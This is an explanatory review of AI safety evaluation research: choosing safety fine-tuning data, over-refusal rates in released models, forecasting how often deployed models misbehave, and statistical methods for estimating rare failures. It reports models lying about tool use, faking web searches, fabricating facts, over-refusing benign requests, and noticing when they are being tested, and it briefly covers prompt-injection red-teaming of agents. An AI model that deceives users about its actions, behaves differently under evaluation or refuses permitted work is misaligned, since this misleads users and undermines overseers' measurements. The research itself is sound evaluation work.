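$R$ measures how much more a response resembles typical refusals than typical harmful answers in the model's internal representations, averaged over all layers. The score is low if the model already refuses and high if it complies, and DataRx picks the examples with the highest scores.

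The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that succeed across the seven tasks and three attack benchmarks. "Paraphrased" examples are safety examples that another model rewrote in the style of the task, which makes them more representative of the inputs the tuned model will see. "Balanced refusals" are refusals of harmful requests, drawn at random in equal numbers from each category of harm.

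| Model | Source of safety data | No safety data | Random | Paraphrased | Balanced refusals | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | BeaverTails | 20.2 | 59.2 | 20.5 | 27.9 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Aegis | 20.2 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BeaverTails | 19.1 | 50.1 | 17.7 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Aegis | 19.1 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | BeaverTails | 78.7 | 88.3 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 62.4 |
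| Mistral 7B | Aegis | 78.7 | 37.8 | 30.1 | 32.9 | 30.0 |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding no safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. Similarly, when the WildJailbreak researchers trained on a mixture of older public safety datasets, compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 59.1% to 66.0%. They suspected that responses labelled as the better of two were often not good enough to imitate.

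DataRx considers only harmful requests with refusals, while the random sample also includes other kinds of examples from the dataset, so comparing the two exaggerates the value of the score. The balanced refusals are a fairer comparison. For Llama 3 on BeaverTails, they account for about 31 points of DataRx's 46-point lead over random selection. On Aegis, DataRx beat them by only one to three points.

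However, the tuned models were less safe in all six combinations of model and dataset when Zhang and colleagues left the model's own reply out of the score and ranked examples only by how strongly the dataset's response resembled a refusal. With Llama 3 and Aegis, for example, the success rate was 3.4% without the model's reply and 0.7% with it.

In another test, they split harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. The prompts the model had answered unsafely made better training data for all three models. But in the 2021 experiments, keeping only questions that fooled a model usually gave worse results than keeping a random selection. One difference is that a standard refusal to a harmful request is unlikely to be a wrong label. These tests also used only harmful requests, while the 2021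 tests included ordinary questions.

Task accuracy generally changed by at most about two points. Over-refusal, which Zhang and colleagues measured with XSTest after training on grade-school mathematics, generally rose as the models became safer. The selected examples were all refusals, and the mathematics problems were too unlike harmful requests to provide a contrast. Adding a few dozen benign requests that resemble harmful ones might reduce over-refusal, but the experiment included none. Held-out mathematics problems may resemble the traffic of a product that only does mathematics fairly closely, but neither the task tests nor the attack benchmarks resemble the traffic of a general assistant.

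### Selected or random examples at the same budget

The advantage of careful selection tends to shrink as the number of safety examples grows. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which introduced the balanced refusals, compared them with random safety examples. With 150 examples, attacks succeeded 20.4% of the time with balanced refusals and 27.4% with random examples. With 500, the rates were 7.8% and 8.7%, a gap about as large as the reported margin of error on each. Without safety data, the rate was roughly 58%, so adding 500 examples of either kind lowered it far more than choosing between them did.

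*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a larger reduction in training data for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Training on 700 examples selected from 40,000 in WildJailbreak gave about the same safety as training on the 5,616 or 21,566 examples kept by two other filters. But the baselines did not include 700 random examples, which might have done nearly as well.

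Two studies that selected data by a model's uncertainty, the classic active learning rule, found little or no benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared uncertainty-based selection of preference data with random selection at matched budgets, and found random selection hard to beat. The candidate responses came from the model being trained, so even a random choice was relevant to its current behaviour. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok, and none of its four selection rules reliably beat random sampling.

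An example's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's parameters, so the gradient's size is one possible measure of how informative the example is. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that examples with large gradients did the most to erode existing safety training. It therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on task examples with gradients of about the median size. Attacks then succeeded 2.7–6.0% of the time, compared with 11.8% for random selection and 16.6% for the baseline. Selection helped here by avoiding the examples that would change the model most.

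Developers should also test the benign examples for safety, as well as for over-refusal. In a 2024 experiment cited in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), fine-tuning a model on 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random benign examples. This suggests that a harmless prompt with a helpful answer can teach a model to comply more generally.

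A red-teamer's success rate is a poor guide to how useful its attacks are for training. *PIPETTE* (2026) used two automated red-teamers to attack agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read, then trained models on each one's attacks. The red-teamer with the higher success rate also produced more attacks. Yet in three of four settings, models trained on its attacks were more vulnerable to the worst of three new attacks than models trained on the other's. A red-teamer could achieve a high success rate by repeating one effective trick, because the rate doesn't measure how much the attacks differ.

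Selection seems to help most when the budget is small and the pool contains many useless or badly labelled examples. If the pool is already clean and relevant, a random sample balanced across kinds of harm is a strong baseline, worth testing before anything more elaborate. But almost all the safety studies here measured success by performance against attacks, so they cannot show which selection method is best for ordinary users.

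### Over-refusal in released models

Developers now report over-refusal for their own models, and the results vary. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures, so safer handling of harmful requests does not always mean more refusals of harmless ones.

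OpenAI also counts unnecessary or judgmental caveats against the model, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems flag as potentially high-risk. The correct response to a prompt can therefore depend on the user, so the training data has to include information about the user as well as the prompt.

Refusals can come from separate filters as well as from the mix of fine-tuning data. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, with added filters for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says the cybersecurity filters still block some benign uses because it chose a wide safety margin. Adding benign twins to the model's training data would not change what these filters block.

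Measured refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two outside evaluations of the earlier Claude Fable 5, which passed some requests to an older model instead of answering them. Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of a broad set of tasks, most of them science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Neither test is a sample of what customers ask. If biology and cybersecurity made up 2% of a customer's requests and the filters blocked all of them but nothing else, 2% of that customer's requests would be refused.

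## How well do red-team results predict how often a deployed model misbehaves?

A set of hard cases can show that a model fails without showing how often it will fail in use. Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, estimates that rate by replaying real conversations with a new model before its release. OpenAI compared the method's forecasts with forecasts based on prompts that had made earlier models fail. The simulation was better at predicting large changes in the rate, but across all categories it did no better than assuming the rate would stay the same.

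### Replaying conversations with a new model

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent traffic and deletes everything that came after each one in its conversation. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders (GPT-5 Thinking with instructions for one category each) mark each reply as acceptable or not. If 25 replies in 100,000 contain hateful content, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on its real replies to check the forecast.

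Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. They fixed the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

The simulation produces only one reply per conversation, so it misses how users adapt to the new model over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

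### A baseline made of past failures

For comparison, Williams and colleagues used Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports scores on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI selected the prompts because they had led to misbehavior, as a red team does when it keeps only its successful attacks. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with prompts that red-teamers wrote, so this is the closest evidence available.

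Failure rates on these prompts are far too high to use as forecasts. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in response to 15.9% of the relevant prompts but in only 0.038% of its replies to users, a difference of about 400 times. Williams and colleagues therefore estimated how the two rates had moved together in the past. If $x_c$ is a model's failure rate on the challenging prompts in category $c$ and $q_c$ is its rate in production, they assumed that

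$$\log q_c=\alpha_c\log x_c+\beta_c.$$

The slope $\alpha_c$ measures how strongly the production rate changes with the test rate. If the slope is 1, doubling the test rate doubles the production rate. A slope of 0 means the predicted production rate is the same whatever the test rate. The researchers fitted a separate line for each category by least squares, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rate from its test rate.

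For hateful content, the three earlier models failed on 11.7%, 15.9% and 2.1% of the challenging prompts, and their production rates were 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 per 100,000, respectively. The log-log slope for these figures is about 0.16, so a tenfold rise in the test failure rate corresponds to a rise of only about 45% in the production rate. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the prompts, which gave a forecast of 18.6 per 100,000, but the rate after release was 39.0.

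Each line has two unknowns and is fitted to only three points, so it can easily be misleading. For help with violent wrongdoing, the slope is about −0.6, because the models that failed more often on the test failed less often in production. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the challenging prompts. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added half a failure to the count. The resulting forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

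The test had a different weakness for extremism. All four models scored zero on the challenging prompts, so it could not detect any difference between them. In production, the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 with the first model to 2.0 with the second, fell to 0.8 with the third, and rose to 4.6 with the fourth.

The relationship is probably weak partly because developers fix the failures they already know about. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the hateful-content prompts fell by 87%, while the production rate fell by 53%.

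### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested this on cases where a problem's rate in production changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. In the 13 cases covered by both the simulation and the baseline, Challenging Prompts, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times and the baseline 7 times.

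The simulation got five cases right that the baseline got wrong, and the reverse never happened. However, all five came from two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. The three extremism cases counted against the baseline because it predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation gets nine out of ten right and the baseline gets seven, a much less decisive result.

Neither method reliably predicted the direction of smaller changes. In the other 14 cases, the simulation was right eight times and the baseline nine times. Many of those changes were probably too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

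### Did the forecasts get the rate right?

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies. The "no change" forecast is GPT-5.2's production rate. Challenging Prompts covers only forbidden content.

| Category | Found after release | Simulation | No change | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
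| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled after GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted this rise almost exactly, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. But the simulation underestimated the rate of calculator hacking, the fake web searches that appeared with GPT-5.1, by a factor of 21.

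Across all three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but forecasting no change in rates would probably also produce a high correlation, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others.

For the formal test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $f$ against the observed rate $r$ by

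$$-r\log f-(1-r)\log(1-f).$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecast of $f=r$ scores best. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse than the no-change forecast, and a one-sided test of whether it was better gave $p=0.66$. This score penalises a twofold error much more heavily in a common category than in a rare one. Fabricated facts and lying about tools therefore had the largest effects, but these nearly cancelled out. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

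The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories. These included eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and three of the other nine. The eight-out-of-11 result makes the simulation look better than it is, because the no-change forecast is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and a developer cannot know in advance which categories they will be.

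The simulation beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with $p=0.047$. The forecasts made before release had given $p=0.13$, and an improved simulation gave $p=0.006$. The researchers then fixed a mistake that had weakened the baseline, which raised $p$ to 0.047. They had already seen the outcomes by then, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

### Where the errors came from

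A forecast can be wrong because users sent different messages to the new model, or because the replay did not reproduce the conditions in which the model would run. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $r(5.4\to5.2)$ be GPT-5.4's failure rate on conversation openings from GPT-5.2's deployment, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ its rate on openings from its own deployment, and $r(5.4)$ its rate in production. Then

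$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the total forecast error. The right side is the error from using old conversation openings multiplied by the error from the replay environment. If old openings doubled the estimate and the environment halved it, the forecast would be correct by luck.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test software for generating replies differed from the production version, a problem they have since fixed. Importance weights on the prompts could not have corrected this error, because the model behaved differently in testing than in production even on the same prompts.

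Newer conversations would probably reduce the remaining error, because failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Part of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during deployment, so the advantage of recent data is uncertain.

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which may edit files or send network requests hundreds of times in one task. Giving an unreleased model real access could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared each simulated session with the real one and picked which was real. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra information. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected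 from guessing, when the simulating model also had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only copies of network services.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation they tried. Many of the test conversations were easy to spot from their format, such as an exam question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

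They also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of test conversations, depending on the evaluation. The rate in replayed conversations was much closer to the rate in real use.

This comparison did not include Challenging Prompts. Those prompts came from real users, so they should be hard for a model to recognise as tests. The poor forecasts from that set are therefore more likely due to how OpenAI selected the prompts. Forecasts from synthetic red-team prompts may be distorted both by how the prompts were chosen and by models recognising them as tests.

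### What the traffic sample leaves out

The ChatGPT sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked its forecasts against traffic with the same exclusions, so the reported accuracy does not apply to the excluded traffic. For example, people who intend to misuse a model may prefer temporary chats, and reweighting the remaining conversations would not show how the model behaves in those chats.

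Using the same graders before and after release can also hide the graders' errors. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000 adds about 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two would still agree even if the true rate were much lower. The measured rate for extremism was only 4.6 per 100,000, and graders have to be extremely accurate for figures that small to be reliable.

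The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour relies on a similar assumption. It found none in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, so Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.4 per 100,000, but only if the audit could detect a problem from a single example. They assumed instead that it would detect any problem that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for even this weaker assumption comes from calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

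### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT traffic because it is private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in production.

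The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. In Williams and colleagues' three-model comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were also correct about which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years out of date, but the estimates are too imprecise to detect a modest change.

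The estimates were much worse for six categories related to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They also report that estimates were off by a factor of only 3.6 on average across all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless a few very large errors dominate the first. Worse estimates for the agentic categories are unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the study have no more than two user messages and few involve tools.

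The graders used the model's private reasoning to judge misalignment, but outside researchers usually cannot see it. Without it, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for replies that concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

### Why did a synthetic audit rank models the same way?

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from different companies, using the models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to test for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight. For those 11 models, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models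 in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the match. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also applies when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, in which case the match is weak evidence about serious misalignment. They do not know which explanation is right, but comparing WildChat results with Petri's separate scores for deception or resistance to oversight would help settle it.

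The two measures may also rank models similarly partly because newer models generally did better on both. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates, so some may be matched incorrectly. They also warn that the judge, an OpenAI model, might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

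Even if Petri scores put models in exactly the same order as their failure rates in deployment, the scores would not measure those rates. If one model misbehaves in 20% of artificial conversations and another in 10%, the first may well misbehave more often in deployment, but its rate there could be one in 1,000 or one in a million.

### Estimating rare responses to a known prompt

Replaying traffic does not help with failures that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure can be that rare because few users send the prompts that cause it, or because the model seldom responds badly to any one prompt. Researchers have made much more progress on rare responses than on rare prompts.

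*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 plainly harmful requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them got at least one harmful answer when the model was sampled 10,000 times per request.

Importance sampling can estimate these rates with fewer answers. The researchers draw $k$ responses from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight them to represent the original:

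$$\hat Q(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Here $x$ is a fixed prompt, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to the response $y_i$. The function $h$ is 1 if a judge considers the response harmful and 0 otherwise.

The developer can calculate both probabilities exactly by multiplying the individual token probabilities. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the same formula for rare inputs, but in that case $p(x)$ has to be the probability that a particular prompt will arrive, which nobody can compute for messages from real users.

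Suppose, as a best case, that the original model fails once in 10,000 responses, the altered one fails half the time, and every harmful response has the same weight of 0.0002. Then 500 responses from the altered model would estimate the original model's failure rate to within about 4.5%. Sampling directly from the original model would take five million responses to do the same. In practice the weights vary widely, and the researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

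They could confirm this only for moderately rare failures. Their reference rates came from 10,000 direct samples, and they left out requests with no failures in those samples. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about once in 10,000 samples, so the reference rates are noisy at that level and can't be used to check much lower estimates.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be wrong for a slightly different one. The researchers had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful responses. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the paraphrases.

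To predict the worst case over many prompts, the researchers therefore used the whole spread of estimates. If a share $s$ of prompts have a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

For example, if $s$ is one in 1,000, the chance is about 63% for 1,000 new prompts. Estimates from 30% of the paraphrased requests predicted the results for the other 70% well. But the split was random, so both parts would have contained paraphrases of the same requests. Real users would send prompts less like those already tested.

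### When the altered model fails in different ways

Importance sampling can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model rarely produces the original model's typical failures. Suppose the original makes mistake A once and mistake B nine times per 100,000 responses, for a total rate of 10 per 100,000. The altered model makes mistake A half the time but mistake B only once in 100,000 responses. About 99% of batches of 1,000 responses from the altered model will contain no B, and the estimate will be about 1 per 100,000, ten times too low. In the remaining batches, a single B has a weight of 9, because the original makes that mistake nine times as often, and raises the estimate to about 900 per 100,000, 90 times too high. Almost every individual estimate is wrong, but the method is still unbiased because the average over all batches is correct.

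Reichherzer and colleagues observed both underestimates and overestimates in tests on code written by fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. In one task, the altered model produced none of the failing programs found by directly sampling the target model, and importance sampling gave 1.3% of the true failure rate. The 95% interval for that ratio ran from 0.8% to 2%, so the estimate looked precise. In another task with no overlap, the estimate was 11 times too high. When the altered model covered nearly all of the target model's failures, importance sampling was usually accurate to within about 40%. An auditor could not know beforehand which case applied, because measuring the overlap requires a large direct sample of the target model's failures.

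Their own method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), extrapolates instead. It adjusts the model's token probabilities by an amount $\alpha$ until failures are common enough to count. It then assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line on the way back:

$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P(\alpha)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha)\hat s}.$$

$\hat P(\alpha)$ is the failure rate measured after the adjustment, and $\beta$ is the setting that corresponds to the model of interest. The slope $\hat s$ comes from how quickly the probabilities of the sampled failures change with $\alpha$, so one batch of labelled responses is enough.

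Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Each estimate used at most about 1,000 labelled responses, plus an average of roughly 2,000 unlabelled ones to find the right adjustment. ALE's estimates were 1.31 and 0.86 times the true rate in the two tasks where importance sampling had failed. It was less accurate when the altered model covered the failures well, and in one such case it overestimated the rate fivefold. The tests used only fixed prompts and short pieces of code, so the straight-line assumption may not hold for long conversations.

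### Sampling without an altered model

Another method uses only the original model but spends more effort on responses that seem to be heading towards failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at intervals and sort its unfinished responses into groups. They copy responses in groups with few members and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. If one response with a weight of 0.001 becomes ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.0001. The final estimate is unbiased however they form the groups.

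The method saved only a modest number of samples. For a story-writing model that produced a toxic story from one prompt about once in 80,000 attempts, the best settings needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping responses only by how toxic they already were made the method less efficient than direct sampling. The paper also ranks several methods by their distance from a reference rate, but that rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories in about a million attempts. The reference rate could easily be off by 28%, which is more than many of the differences between the methods.

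The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the responses have been collected. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, which raised the true rate of responses counted as toxic from about 4 to 29 per 100,000. Estimates that reused importance samples chosen for the old threshold were about 60% too low, because the altered model that produced the samples had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Estimates from two settings of the new method were within 2% of the true rate. Developers who expect to revise a safety policy should therefore be wary of reusing samples from a model altered to violate the old policy.

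All these methods need detailed access to the model, which outside auditors of commercial systems seldom have. They also depend on a judge, whose false alarms can easily outnumber failures this rare.

### Rare prompts are still the harder problem

Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it answers any prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Both fail once in a million messages on average. Importance sampling over responses could estimate the first model's failure rate from a modest sample of prompts. For the second model, a sample of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly include none that cause failure, and generating more responses to those prompts would not help.

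Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied rare inputs under much easier conditions. They estimated how often an input drawn at random from an artificial distribution would make a language model with one to four layers choose a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero.

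Methods that searched the model's internal activations avoided most of these zeros, but one consistently overestimated the lowest probabilities. The method that Parulekar and Liu propose was closer on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which was better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised missed dangers. Overestimating was an advantage when the penalty was heavy, as a developer might want for catastrophic failures.

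Extrapolating from the worst results in a test set cannot fully solve the problem either. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) shows that a common extrapolation method usually overestimates failures at deployment scale, which is the safer error. But the method can underestimate them if the test set contains no example of a rare kind of prompt on which the model often fails.

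## How can one sampling plan serve both aims?

A developer can measure a rare failure with fewer samples if they have some idea of where it occurs. Suppose an automatic screen flags 1% of messages, and the model fails on 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is then 0.299%, and two-thirds of the failures come from flagged messages. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include only about 100 flagged ones.

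### Sampling each group separately

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The developer multiplies each group's observed failure rate $\hat r_h$ by the group's share of traffic $W_h$, then adds the results:

$$\hat R=\sum_h W_h\,\hat r_h,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\sum_h\frac{W_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h},\qquad \sigma_h=\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}.$$

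Here $n_h$ is the number of labels in the group, $r_h$ is its true failure rate and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Because selection within each group is random, a poor screen makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that a fixed number of labels gives the smallest variance when each group's share of them is proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$, the group's fraction of all messages times its standard deviation. That product is $0.01\times0.4=0.004$ for flagged messages and $0.99\times0.0316\approx0.0313$ for the rest, so flagged messages get about 11% of the labels. With this split, one more label would reduce the variance by the same amount in either group, so moving labels between the groups cannot help.

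| How 10,000 labels are divided | Flagged messages labelled | Failures found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 100 | 30 | 0.055 |
| In proportion to group size | 100 | 30 | 0.051 |
| Neyman allocation | 1,133 | 235 | 0.035 |
| Even split | 5,000 | 1,005 | 0.045 |

Random sampling would need about 24,000 labels to match the Neyman allocation. The even split finds the most failures but measures the overall rate less precisely, because it leaves only 5,000 labels for the 99% of traffic that produces a third of the failures.

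The developer has to guess the failure rates before choosing the allocation, but a rough guess is usually good enough. If the developer guessed that the model fails on 0.01% of unflagged messages when the true rate is 0.1%, flagged messages would get 29% of the labels, and the standard error would rise only to 0.038 points. If labelling takes longer in one group than in the other, the developer divides each product by the square root of the time per label. For example, if a flagged message takes four times as long to review, the flagged group's share of the labels falls from 11% to 6%.

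Liu and colleagues, who grouped test questions by a cheaper model's uncertainty, had no failure rates to start from. They had the cheaper model answer each question ten times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They used the average of this figure in each group, $p_h$, as a substitute for the failure rate, and made each group's share of the labels proportional to

$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\right),$$

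where $N_h$ is the number of questions in the group. In one test on exam questions, the mean squared error was 83.7% of the error under random sampling. It would have been 82.8% with the true standard deviations, and was about 91% with equal or proportional shares. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15–28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision.

The constant 0.75 guarantees some labels for a group in which the cheaper model always agrees with itself. But it keeps the allocation close to proportional, because the square root is never above 0.5. Even with the correct failure rates, this formula would give flagged messages only 1.5% of the labels in the example above, and the standard error would be 0.046 points. A developer measuring rare failures should therefore use a much smaller constant. Liu and colleagues also chose benchmarks whose answers a program could check,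 whereas safety labels are noisier.

### Active testing

Active testing gives every message its own selection probability. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the correct label $y$ for each input. They then choose inputs in proportion to the loss that the surrogate expects the tested model $f$ to have:

$$q(x)\propto\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big],$$

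where $\pi$ is the surrogate's prediction. The LURE weights described earlier then correct the estimate. On two simpler sets of images, this took about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, and on a harder one about half.

The surrogate has to make different mistakes from the tested model. When Kossen and colleagues used an image classifier as its own surrogate, the estimates were worse than with random sampling, probably because the classifier was confident in its mistakes. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a simpler model that needs less compute. For safety testing, this is a reason to choose a surrogate from a different model family.

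Sampling in proportion to expected loss works well if the surrogate can predict almost exactly which responses will fail. It works badly if the surrogate can only predict a failure rate of 20% for flagged messages and 0.1% for the others. Flagged messages would then get 67% of the labels, and the standard error would be 0.055 points, no better than with random sampling. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is better to sample in proportion to the square root of the predicted failure rate, which gives flagged messages 12.5% of the labels, close to the Neyman allocation. Kossen and colleagues did save labels when they estimated accuracy, also a yes-or-no measure, possibly because they set a minimum selection probability for every image.

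A developer normally runs such a test once and needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses with replacement and measuring how much the average varies. Once a run had at least 100 labels, their nominal 95% intervals for the mean squared error contained the true value about 94% of the time in most cases. But if the sample contains no failures, every resampled average is zero, so the method estimates the error as zero. In that case, it is safer to use the rule of three for each group separately.

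### Why training needs a different allocation

The Neyman allocation makes one estimate as precise as possible, but training needs examples that change the model. The even split in the table above supplies about four times as many failures, along with about 4,000 flagged messages that the model handled properly. Many of these messages will be harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they can partly substitute for benign twins.

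Testing also requires more ambiguous messages than training does. If labelers will always disagree about whether the model should answer a certain kind of question, those questions add a lot to the variance of a measured failure rate, so a test needs many of them. Training needs fewer because a model soon learns all it can from them. Kossen and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with pictures of clothing, where choosing test images by expected information gain, which ignores irreducible disagreement, gave worse estimates than choosing them by raw uncertainty.

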